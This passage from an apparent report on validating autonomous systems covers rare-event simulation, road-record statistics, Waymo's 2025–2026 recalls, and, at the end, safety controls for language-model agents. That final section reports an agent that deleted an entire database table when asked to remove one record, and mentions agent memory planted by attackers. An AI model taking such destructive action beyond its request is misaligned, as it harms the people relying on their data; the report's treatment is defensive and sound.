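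| Generative model | 1,000 | 300 | 3% |

Adaptive stress testing produced far more collisions than the generative model, but its collisions followed one pattern and required sensor errors that were much less likely. The generative model's nine collisions were more varied. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planning software. They assumed the size of the sensor errors instead of measuring it, and they left the gap between simulation and reality for later work.

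### Turning a search into an estimate

None of the percentages in the table is a crash rate, because both searches made collisions common on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for this. Engineers draw scenarios from a distribution *q* that favours dangerous ones, and weight each failure by how much *q* exaggerated its probability:

*r* = (1/*n*) × Σ *F*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*), summed over all *n* runs.

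Suppose the true rate is one failure per million scenarios, and the sampler raises it to one in a hundred by making every failing scenario 10,000 times as common.

| | Random sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the runs | 1 per million | 1 per hundred |
| Runs needed for about 100 failures | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Estimated true rate | 1 per million | 1 per million |
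| Time at the truck simulator's pace | 150 years | 5.5 days |

According to *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025), the sampler must be able to draw every scenario in which the system fails. If it never samples from a dangerous region, the estimate leaves out that region's failures, and the results don't show that they are missing.

The estimate can be badly wrong even when the sampler could in principle reach every failure. For example, a drone might crash if the crosswind is more than 4 standard deviations to the right of its average, or more than 3.6 to the left. The engineers know only about the crashes in rightward winds, so they draw winds centred on 4 standard deviations to the right. After 10,000 runs they will typically estimate about 32 crashes per million flights, with a calculated error of 2 percent. The true figure is 191 per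 million, but their sampler would produce a dangerous leftward wind only about once in 70 trillion draws.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in examples of exactly this form, the results can settle on the wrong number while the usual check on their spread looks reassuring.

Drawing some of the runs from the ordinary distribution is a partial safeguard. If the drone's engineers did this with 1,000 of their 10,000 runs, they would have about a 15 percent chance of seeing a crash on the side they had overlooked. That one crash would raise their estimate more than thirtyfold, so they would almost certainly notice. But if the overlooked crashes happened once per million flights, the chance of seeing one would be 0.1 percent.

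Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, then estimate the probability that a scenario falls inside it. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate, so any error overstates the risk. The guarantee assumes that any scenario more extreme than a failing one also fails. That is plausible for the closing speed between two cars, but it may not hold for object size, because a learned system might misread a medium-sized object and recognise a large one.

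### Accelerated driving tests

The best-known use of importance sampling on driverless cars appears in Feng, Sun and colleagues' *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They built simulated traffic from records of ordinary driving, then trained the surrounding vehicles to make a dangerous move at selected moments. Most moments in traffic are useless for learning about crashes, so they trained the vehicles only on the critical ones, discarding more than 99 percent of the time steps in one comparison.

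On a two-lane highway, random sampling needed 190 million tests to reach the target precision. The accelerated method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. If every failure had carried the same weight, it would have needed only about 9,000.

Feng and colleagues compared the accelerated results with more than 200 million ordinary simulated tests. The crash types, impact speeds and near misses matched within the precision of the tests. Both sets of tests used the same traffic model, so the match confirms the weighting but doesn't show how closely the model resembles real traffic. The team then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, so the tests included real steering, brakes and road surfaces. The crash estimates reached the target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other.

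One version of their sampler underestimated the crash rate, which they could see by comparing its estimate with the result from ordinary testing. A company that uses accelerated testing to avoid 190 million runs won't have that result for comparison.

They also varied only the road layout and the moving objects, which are two of the six layers in a common scheme for describing driving scenes. They did not vary the other layers, which cover things such as weather and roadworks.

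Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) extended this work to pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones in *TeraSim*. They gave each dangerous event a triggering condition and a probability calibrated against crash statistics. In one run, a vehicle cut in ahead of a car driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car braked to a stop and then pulled away so cautiously that the vehicle behind ran into it. Nobody had scripted this sequence, and the car would have passed a test that ended once it had avoided the first vehicle.

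One study estimated from about 6,000 simulated runs that Autoware's planning software would crash once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The software received perfect information about its surroundings, so poor sensing can't explain the figure. The planner may be that weak, or the simulated traffic may be harsher than real traffic. Engineers would need to compare the simulation with real drives by the same software before using such an estimate in a safety case.

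*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates from simulation without evidence that they reflect what would happen on the road. A failure rate depends on the realism of the whole simulation, including the runs in which nothing went wrong. An individual failure needs less evidence, because engineers can try to reproduce a simulated crash on a test track. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which even a crude simulator exposed faults in a robot's navigation.

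### Learned worlds and rare scenes

Designers of a conventional simulator have to build each object and write rules for its behaviour, whereas a learned world model generates scenes from patterns in its training data. Waymo (2026) announced a world model that produces matching camera and lidar data. Its example scenes include a tornado, a driver leaving the road and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it.

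Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo says this lets it simulate situations its own cars haven't recorded, such as an encounter with an elephant.

A simulated scene can look realistic even when the vehicles in it move or respond incorrectly. Sun and colleagues warned in 2025 that world models often simulated vehicle physics and interactions between road users poorly, and that the errors grew as a simulation went on. Newer models may do better. Waymo's examples show a wide range of scenes, but a convincing picture of a flood is weak evidence that the simulated car floats, stalls or loses grip at the right depth. Engineers could check this by measuring how a real car moves in shallow water and comparing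 the results with the simulation, but they would have little real data to compare for a tornado.

### AI agents that propose edge cases

In October 2026 Hodge and colleagues published a framework that runs entirely on a laptop and uses language models to design the tests. One model takes a description of the robot, its surroundings and its safety requirements, and proposes four scenarios. A second model criticises them and the first revises them. The simulator then runs each scenario 50 times. If the robot fails in at least five runs, collides more than 24 times or reaches too few of its targets, the framework prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise it prompts for scenarios that differ from the recent ones.

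In one test, a simulated robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. The language models and two random generators each produced 512 scenarios. The robot failed more often and had more collisions in the language models' scenarios. The worst of these had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, and the robot collided 89 times in 50 runs.

The comparison somewhat favors the language models, because they usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the largest numbers allowed, while the random generators varied both. Testing a random generator fixed at those maximums would have shown how much of the difference came from the layouts. The language models did place obstacles in rings, arcs and blocking lines, which random placement rarely produces.

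To keep the scenarios realistic, the researchers put the rules of the simulated room into the instructions, had the second model check for violations and watched some of the runs themselves. A few scenarios still exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles. A failure in one of those doesn't count against a robot designed for at most 10, so Hodge and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits with ordinary code. They acknowledge that success in the simulated room may not carry over to a real one.

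### What a coverage figure leaves out

Engineers also need to know how much of the operating domain their tests have covered. They can measure the number of values tested for each parameter, the number of combinations tested, or the share of real driving that resembles a tested scenario. Hodge and colleagues mapped the obstacles' positions and found that random sampling covered the room more evenly than the language models did. They say their framework has no absolute measure of coverage because its purpose is to find unknown scenarios.

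High coverage can come from very little testing. With 20 conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, darkness and a nearby cyclist, a common target is to test every pair in all four ways: both present, both absent, or either one present without the other. Eight well-chosen tests achieve this for all 190 pairs, so a developer could truthfully report 100 percent coverage of pairs after trying eight of about a million possible combinations. Those tests can still miss a particular combination of three or more conditions, like the one behind the Tempe crash.

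A different weakness of measuring coverage by distance is that a small untested share of driving can carry much of the risk. If the tested scenarios represent 99.9 percent of the distance driven, the remaining 0.1 percent is still 1,000 km in every million. At one harm per 500 km, those 1,000 km would produce two harms, the full number allowed per million kilometres in the earlier example.

Coverage is the percentage of listed conditions that have been tested, so a condition nobody listed doesn't lower it. If an engineer notices that low winter sun is missing and adds it to the list, coverage falls even though the tests haven't changed. Coverage figures are useful for finding listed conditions that haven't been tested, and a safety case should include the list alongside the percentage.

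*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the space of failures. A long list of simulated crashes may therefore contain many versions of one fault.

### Can a search find what nobody thought of?

One objection to all these methods is that they only rearrange what designers put in or what the training data already contains. The truck search could vary where another vehicle appeared to be, but it could not discover a fault in the map. Another of Waymo's examples, a tropical street covered in snow, combines two familiar things. Adaptive stress testing found that ACAS X could give three aircraft the same instruction to climb, but the developers already knew about that problem.

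Other evidence favors searching for failures over random testing. Hodge and colleagues describe an earlier search, on an industrial robot, that created new obstacle layouts from the ones that caused the most trouble and found failures that manual and random tests often missed. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), a search found failures that were more severe and more likely than those found by random sampling, and the researchers reported them to the system's engineers before deployment.

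The objection seems right about individual parameters, because a search can't add one that its designers left out, but wrong about combinations. Many dangerous surprises are combinations, as in Tempe, and a search can try more of them than an engineer could write down. A world model trained on videos from all over the world reduces the problem of missing parameters but doesn't remove it, because a person or program still has to choose to generate something like the elephant.

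### Withholding whole families of scenarios

To measure how an agent handles unexpected situations, engineers can sort scenarios into families, such as animals on the road, loads falling from lorries and people directing traffic by hand. They keep one family out of the design, the training data and the calibration of the novelty detector, then test the agent on it. Repeating this with other families shows how often the agent acts safely in kinds of situation it was not prepared for.

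Withholding individual scenarios at random is a much weaker test. If the training data include 900 encounters with deer, another 100 will mostly resemble them.

Hodge and colleagues' robot faced a mild version of such a test. It trained with obstacles of a single size, five fixed and five placed at random. The test scenarios had up to ten movable obstacles, some of them three times as large. This measures how well the robot handles harder versions of a familiar task, which is easier than handling a new kind of task. Marques and colleagues' driving monitor missed its detection target in scenarios absent from its calibration data. Testing only on familiar scenarios would not have revealed this shortfall.

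These tests can supply numbers for the earlier risk calculation, in which the detector could miss at most about 24 percent of novel situations. If it caught all 11 withheld families, engineers could be 95 percent confident that it would miss no more than 24 percent of families like them. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would require about 300 families without a miss. Running each family a thousand times doesn't help much, because runs within a family are not independent examples of novel situations.

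The calculation also assumes that the withheld families represent the surprises the agent will meet in operation. Somebody had to think of each family, and naturally occurring surprises may be harder to detect, as Huang and colleagues found with their surgical robot. Outsiders can choose the families to reduce this bias, but only operation can show which new kinds of event occur.

Withholding a family from the training data also means that the tested agent differs slightly from the one the company sells, because the company will want to train the released agent on everything it has. The result then applies more to the company's way of building agents than to the product. Alternatively, an independent tester can keep a secret set of families and try them on the finished agent. Each family works only once, because it is no longer unforeseen once the engineers learn why the agent failed. If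 the agent contains a model trained on a vast collection of images or text, the tester may be unable to confirm that a family is new to the agent.

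## What operating experience can show, and what to do when a fix fails

An agent's operating record can include situations that no tester thought of, because nobody chooses what the agent meets in operation. The record also shows how often harm happens, which a simulation can only estimate. But a short clean record is weak evidence, and a long one may come from an older version of the software or from roads unlike those where the agent drives now.

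### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has completed *n* trips without a crash, and each trip independently carried the same probability *p* of one. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest *p* that is still plausible by setting this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 trips without a crash, the 95 percent upper limit on the crash rate is about 3 per 1,000 trips. The same rule works for miles.

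*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take nearly 100 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate.

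Large fleets have made the smallest of these figures attainable. If 4,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in just under two years. Regulators ask for far less before they allow a car on the road. California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Even if a car had no crash in 50,000 miles, the rule of three would only put its crash rate below about one per 17,000 miles. A test of that length can rule out a bad system, but most of the evidence that a system is safe has to come from other sources.

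### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

The rule of three leaves out everything the engineers learned before the car started driving. Conservative Bayesian inference includes that knowledge with as few assumptions as possible. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible crash rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. In the conservative version, engineers state only one belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the crash rate is no higher than some design goal. Many probability distributions are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that least supports the safety claim.

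Let *q* be the design goal, *r* the higher rate that the safety case promises not to exceed, and *θ* the engineers' starting confidence that the true rate is at most *q*. The least favourable belief puts the whole of *θ* exactly at *q* and the rest just above *r*, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without an event, the confidence that the rate is at most *r* is at least

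*C* = *θ* × exp(−*qn*) / [*θ* × exp(−*qn*) + (1 − *θ*) × exp(−*rn*)].

Suppose *r* is the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used and *q* is a tenth of it.

| Starting confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the distance by more than two thirds, but engineers who start out undecided get no reduction compared with the plain rule. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

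Proofs, simulated searches and tests on withheld families of scenarios can add to a road record by supporting the 90 percent figure. That figure is also the method's weak point, since overconfident engineers will reach the target too soon. The formula also covers only a record with no events. After one death, the least favourable belief would put all of *θ* on a rate of exactly zero, which the death has ruled out, so the guaranteed confidence would drop to zero. To keep using the method, engineers must also state a rate below which they believe no car could fall.

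### Updates, new places and new vehicles

All these calculations assume that the same agent keeps driving under the same conditions. Driverless-car companies often release new software, and any update can make this assumption false.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator NHTSA, describes such a case. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, when some cars had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. The failure required both the old features and the new predictions, so the millions of miles driven before the release could not have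 revealed it.

On the strictest view, miles driven on earlier versions don't count as evidence for a new release. If the fleet of 4,000 cars got new software every two months, it would drive about 24 million miles on each version. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, over 11 times the human rate. Pooling the miles from all versions gives a much lower limit, but it is valid only if no update made the cars less safe. A company can justify giving the earlier miles some weight if it replays recorded situations through the new version and examines every difference in behaviour. It can then start with high confidence based on the old record and use the new miles to test it. However, replays miss some faults because the recorded road users can't react to what the new software does.

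A fleet's operating area can change as well as its software. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which covered more of northern and southern California and a new type of vehicle. Miles driven in San Francisco are some evidence of how safely a fleet will drive in San Diego, but weaker evidence for a road type that is rare in the record. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles, with only 1 million on freeways and no crashes there, the upper limit on its freeway crash rate is 3 per million miles, regardless of its record on the other 99 million.

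### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A log of unusual events can also provide an estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea that Alan Turing had during their wartime codebreaking. If a log holds *N* events and *f* of them are of a type that appears only once, the chance is about *f*/*N*. If 40 of 10,000 logged events are the only ones of their type, the estimate is 0.4 percent.

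This works because 40 of the 10,000 logged events are the only ones of their type, so each would have been new if the log had held only the other 9,999. If the next event comes from the same source as the logged ones, the chance that it is new should also be about 40 in 10,000.

The estimate is fairly precise for such a simple rule. If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of about 0.2 to 0.6 percent. At 0.4 percent, the fleet would meet a new type about once every 250 unusual events.

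It rests on several assumptions:

- The next events come from the same mix as the logged ones. A new city, a new season or a software update can break this assumption overnight.
- The events are independent. If seven cars meet the same roadworks on one night, the log gains seven events of one type, and that type no longer counts as seen once. The estimate falls although the fleet has met the situation only once, so engineers should count the roadworks rather than the cars.
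- The log is complete. A car that drives through a strange situation without noticing may leave no entry, and the missed events could well be the strangest.
- Someone has chosen sensible types. If "obstacle in the road" is one type, almost nothing is ever new. If every detail counts, every event is new and the estimate is 100 percent.

The figure also doesn't distinguish dangerous types from harmless ones. An engineer who wants to use it in a safety case could settle the definitions of the types in advance, predict how many new types the next 10,000 events will contain, and then count them. A run of correct predictions would be decent evidence that the log represents the roads the fleet drives on.

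### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the longest record of driving without anyone at the wheel. In November 2026 it was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Percentages like these should be reported with their counts. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 2. That is a 95 percent reduction, but a count of 2 is compatible with a long-run average of anything from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 82 to 99 percent. Even 82 percent would be very good. The uncertainty matters more when someone divides the record by city, road type or kind of crash and few events remain in each part.

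Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, published the method and results in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and compared them with human crash rates for similar vehicles, road types and places. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Crashes of this type with a reported injury were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent interval 87 to 99), and those with an airbag deployment were 91 percent less frequent (76 to 98). Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 crash types.

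Waymo supplied the mileage for this comparison and its staff did the analysis, though others can check the crash reports. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so the size of Waymo's advantage in those crashes depends partly on an estimate of how many are missing. Beating the average human driver is also easier than matching a competent and careful one. These points could shrink the advantage, but they are unlikely to explain a 96 percent difference at junctions.

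The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths and freeway driving. At the average US death rate, drivers would be involved in about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even zero deaths would be weak evidence of a lower rate. The data also end in January 2025, before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

### The freeway closures of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Waymo's cars were carrying passengers on freeways in five metropolitan areas and had repeatedly driven into lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the spring incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives details of the autumn incidents from a later recall filing that year.

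| Date in 2026 | What happened | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars noticed and responded to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall and updated the software from 16 to 29 June |
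| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered closed freeway lanes | California barred the cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationally and then filed another recall |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo said its cars had entered construction zones because the software failed to recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, 17 days after deciding on the recall.

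The update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in words that Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes from the filing. Three cars drove into closed lanes within days. (Potter dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 near Burlingame to 5 November, which would put it before the update. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the filing's date of 9 November.)

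California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, citing the recurring entries and a separate incident in which a Waymo car seemed to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. A DMV spokesman told KQED that these events came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the entries in May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026).

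On 19 November the company filed the new recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. It was still working on a remedy, and it said the incidents had involved no collisions or injuries (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

Waymo's own filings list 24 entries in seven months, with new ones after each of three attempts to prevent them, so it is hard to accept a company spokesperson's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". But the counts don't show whether the fixes helped. Six entries could be a high rate if the cars had met ten closures and a low one if they had met a thousand. To judge a fix, a regulator needs to know how many closures the cars met before and after it, and how many they handled correctly.

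### Did the school-bus fix work?

The school-bus fault followed a similar course. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and found the cause. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and had installed it in every affected car by 17 November. By then it knew of 12 related citations but no collisions. In December, it decided on a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

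On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether that fix was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta had recorded another six.

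NHTSA is also trying to determine what caused the later incidents, which matters for judging Waymo's process. The fix may have failed to remove the original fault, or it may have removed that fault but left others that produce the same behaviour. In the second case, Waymo diagnosed one cause correctly but stopped looking too soon.

### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

A fleet can have a far lower crash rate than human drivers overall and still be much worse than they are in one kind of situation, because the overall rate weights each situation by its share of the miles driven. If construction zones made up 0.1 percent of the miles, for example, crashing much more often than human drivers there would add little to the fleet's overall rate.

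| | Share of miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Driverless injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zones | 0.1% | 8 | 160 |
| All other driving | 99.9% | 4.0 | 0.64 |
| Total | 100% | 4.0 | 0.80 |

In construction zones, the driverless cars are 20 times as dangerous as human drivers, but they have 80 percent fewer crashes overall. Eliminating the construction-zone problem would improve the overall figure only from 0.80 to 0.64, so a company that watched the average could easily put off fixing it.

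Waymo's average crash rates barely reflect how its cars handle closures. A car that drives through a closed lane and hits nobody adds a few miles and no crash to the record, which very slightly improves the crash rate. The risk is visible only if someone counts the entries themselves. Eleven entries without a collision in October and November show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a collision was below about 24 percent per entry. Even that assumes the 11 entries were independent, and three of them happened together.

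The people at risk are also different. Passengers and other drivers benefit from fewer crashes at junctions, while construction workers on a closed freeway face the danger of a car driving through the cones. A worker could reasonably object to an argument that fewer junction crashes offset that danger.

Cars that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but seven cars with the same software may all misread it, as happened on 18 May. The expected number of harmful events in a year may be the same, but they come in clusters, because every car in the fleet that passes a badly marked closure can drive into it.

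Both findings belong in the safety case, under separate claims. The average supports the claim that the cars reduce harm overall. The closures count against the claim that the cars are acceptably safe in every situation the domain includes, even if the crash rate elsewhere is low.

### Releasing in stages

A company can limit the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a few cars at first. Suppose an update makes a car fail once per 100,000 miles, and the fleet again has 4,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day. By the rule of three, the cars with the update need to drive 300,000 miles for a 95 percent chance of showing the fault at least once. Waymo took 38 days from the first known case of the school-bus fault to decide on a fix, so this example assumes that the faulty software stays on the road for 38 days after somebody notices the fault.

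| Share of the fleet with the update | Days for a 95% chance of seeing the fault | Failures in the following 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 15 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 152 |

Releasing an update to a small part of the fleet first takes longer to reveal a fault, but it limits the number of failures while engineers work out what is wrong. Releasing it to the whole fleet at once reveals the fault within a day and then causes about four more failures every day. A compromise is to start with a small share of the cars and move to a larger one after a fixed number of miles without a failure, keeping the old version ready to restore. The choice is harder when the update repairs a dangerous fault, because the remaining cars keep that fault until they are updated. Waymo spread its school-bus fix over 12 days.

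Miles are often the wrong unit for deciding when a stage is complete. A tenth of the fleet could run an update throughout July, drive millions of miles and meet hardly any school buses. Engineers can instead require a minimum number of encounters with each situation the update could affect. If the cars meet 300 stopped school buses and stay stopped at all of them, the chance that a car drives on is below about 1 percent per encounter. That limit is still too high for a fleet that meets thousands of buses, so engineers also need evidence from simulated and staged encounters.

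The cars in the first stage should also drive where the update is most likely to go wrong. A clean record in quiet suburbs is weak evidence of how the update will perform in the city centre.

### Warning signs and triggers

Crashes are rare enough that a company can't wait for them to learn whether something is wrong. It needs leading indicators, events that happen more often than harm and tend to come before it. For a driverless car these could include:

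- entries into closed lanes, and traffic citations
- gaps to other vehicles shorter than the safe distance
- occasions when the runtime monitor overrides the main controller
- novelty alarms, and types of event that are new to the log
- requests to remote staff, and how long the cars wait for answers, which would have given warning of the queue during San Francisco's power cut

An indicator is useful only while it tracks harm. If engineers make the novelty detector less sensitive, it raises fewer alarms, but the cars are no safer. Outside reports, such as the violations that schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded, help catch this because the company doesn't control them. The new UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use, but how early that monitoring reveals a problem depends on the choice of indicators.

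The company also has to decide in advance what it will do when an indicator rises. People who have spent months on a feature will find reasons to call one more incident a fluke, and a written trigger makes that harder. Suppose the safety case allows one entry into a closed lane per 10 million freeway miles, and the fleet drives 1 million freeway miles a month. If the cars just meet the standard, there is about a 10 percent chance of one or more separate entries in a month, and about a 0.5 percent chance of two or more. A sensible rule might be to investigate after one entry in a month and take the cars off freeways after two. If several cars enter the same closure, they should count as one entry in this calculation, but as more than one when judging how much harm they could have done.

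After a fix, the trigger should be stricter. The company has said that it found and removed the cause, so a single new failure of the same kind is strong evidence that it was wrong. Under such a rule, Waymo would have taken its cars off the freeways after the first entry in October and kept them off until engineers could explain it. Instead, the cars stayed on the freeways through eight incidents.

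Regulators can use triggers too. According to Inside Global Tech, California's rules let the DMV revoke a permit for an "imminent hazard" or an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. The DMV can therefore act on a pattern nobody foresaw, but a company can't tell in advance how many incidents will be too many.

If the cars really do have 80 percent fewer injury crashes, taking them out of service makes passengers who go back to human drivers less safe, so the company should remove no more of the operating domain than it needs to. But it can only exclude conditions that the cars or the dispatchers can detect. Ideally, Waymo would have excluded only freeways with closed lanes, but its cars didn't always recognise a closed lane. Dispatchers can use published schedules to route cars around planned closures, but unplanned closures aren't on any schedule, so the company had to exclude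 freeways altogether.

Waymo had the same difficulty with floods. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company had no final remedy, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps by 20 April (NHTSA letter, 2026). Weather is easier to check in advance than the depth of water in a particular lane.

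### Testing the fix on variants

Engineers naturally test a fix by replaying the incident that led to it, which shows whether the new software handles that incident. The Waymo recalls suggest that a successful replay may show little about the next one. In April the cars passed signs closing a ramp, and in May they drove between cones that marked off the adjacent lane. A fix built around ramp signs and planned closures would not necessarily help a car already on the freeway interpret a line of cones.

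Engineers can generate variants by starting with the suspected cause and listing everything else that could trigger it. According to the freeway and school-bus filings, the software in each case had two reasonable aims and gave the wrong one priority. It put avoiding other hazards on the freeway ahead of staying out of the construction zone, and keeping out of the way of a priority vehicle ahead of waiting for the school bus. A test set for either fix should therefore bring the two aims into conflict in many ways. For the freeway, these might include debris in the open lane beside the cones, a lorry drifting over the line, a police car blocking the way, and other drivers going through the cones.

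Such tests should also check for the opposite mistake. The June software ranked construction zones higher relative to other hazards, so engineers should test whether a car will still cross a line of cones if that is the only way to avoid someone lying in the road. A car that now always waits behind a school bus might block an ambulance.

Another of Waymo's recalls in November 2026 shows how small the difference between variants can be. A car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. A test with the officer in plain view throughout would not have revealed the problem. Engineers can vary when the officer is hidden, for how long and by what, and the search methods used before release will find the worst combinations faster than people can.

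Some of the variants should come from people who did not write the fix, and the engineers who did should not see these variants until the fix is finished. This is the same precaution as withholding whole families of scenarios from training, applied to a single repair.

Finally, the company needs enough real encounters to show that the failure has become rarer. Suppose a car used to enter one in every 100 closures it met. Even if the fix did nothing, the car would have a 61 percent chance of meeting the next 50 closures without entering one, so a few weeks without an entry are weak evidence. After 300 closures without an entry, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the rate has fallen below its old level, but they need 3,000 to show that it has fallen tenfold.

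Before the DMV reopens the freeways, it wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather data on how the cars handle closures while someone is there to brake. Those tests will be stronger evidence if the company records what the software would have done each time a specialist took over, and if it reports how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered.

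## Applying the same steps to software agents built on language models

A software agent built on a language model acts through files, accounts and web services. It receives a request in ordinary words, chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again, sometimes for hours. It can usually pause without creating a hazard, so it has more chances than a car to check a doubtful fact or ask someone. But a single step can do irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential message to the wrong person.

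### Where the operating domain ends

Car engineers can describe a domain by its roads, speeds and weather. The nearest equivalent for a software agent is a list of the folders, accounts and websites it may use, but that list leaves out much of what makes an action safe. For example, an agent may have permission to delete files in a folder that colleagues have since started to share. Safety also depends on the wording of the request. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a failure, catalogued by Microsoft, in which an agent asked to "get rid of" one record deleted the entire database table. Access rules might not have prevented this, since an agent with permission to delete one record can often delete the rest.

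Telling an agent where its domain ends doesn't enforce the limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

### Acting only when every remaining possibility allows it

Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, propose a controller that sits between an agent and its tools and decides whether the evidence is good enough to act on. They designed it for agents with long-term memory, whose notes may be out of date, contradictory or planted by an attacker. It works like this:

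1. The controller lists possible states of the world, using the agent's notes, what it can observe now, recent tool results and policy rules. A language model may suggest some of them.
2. It removes any state that firm evidence contradicts.
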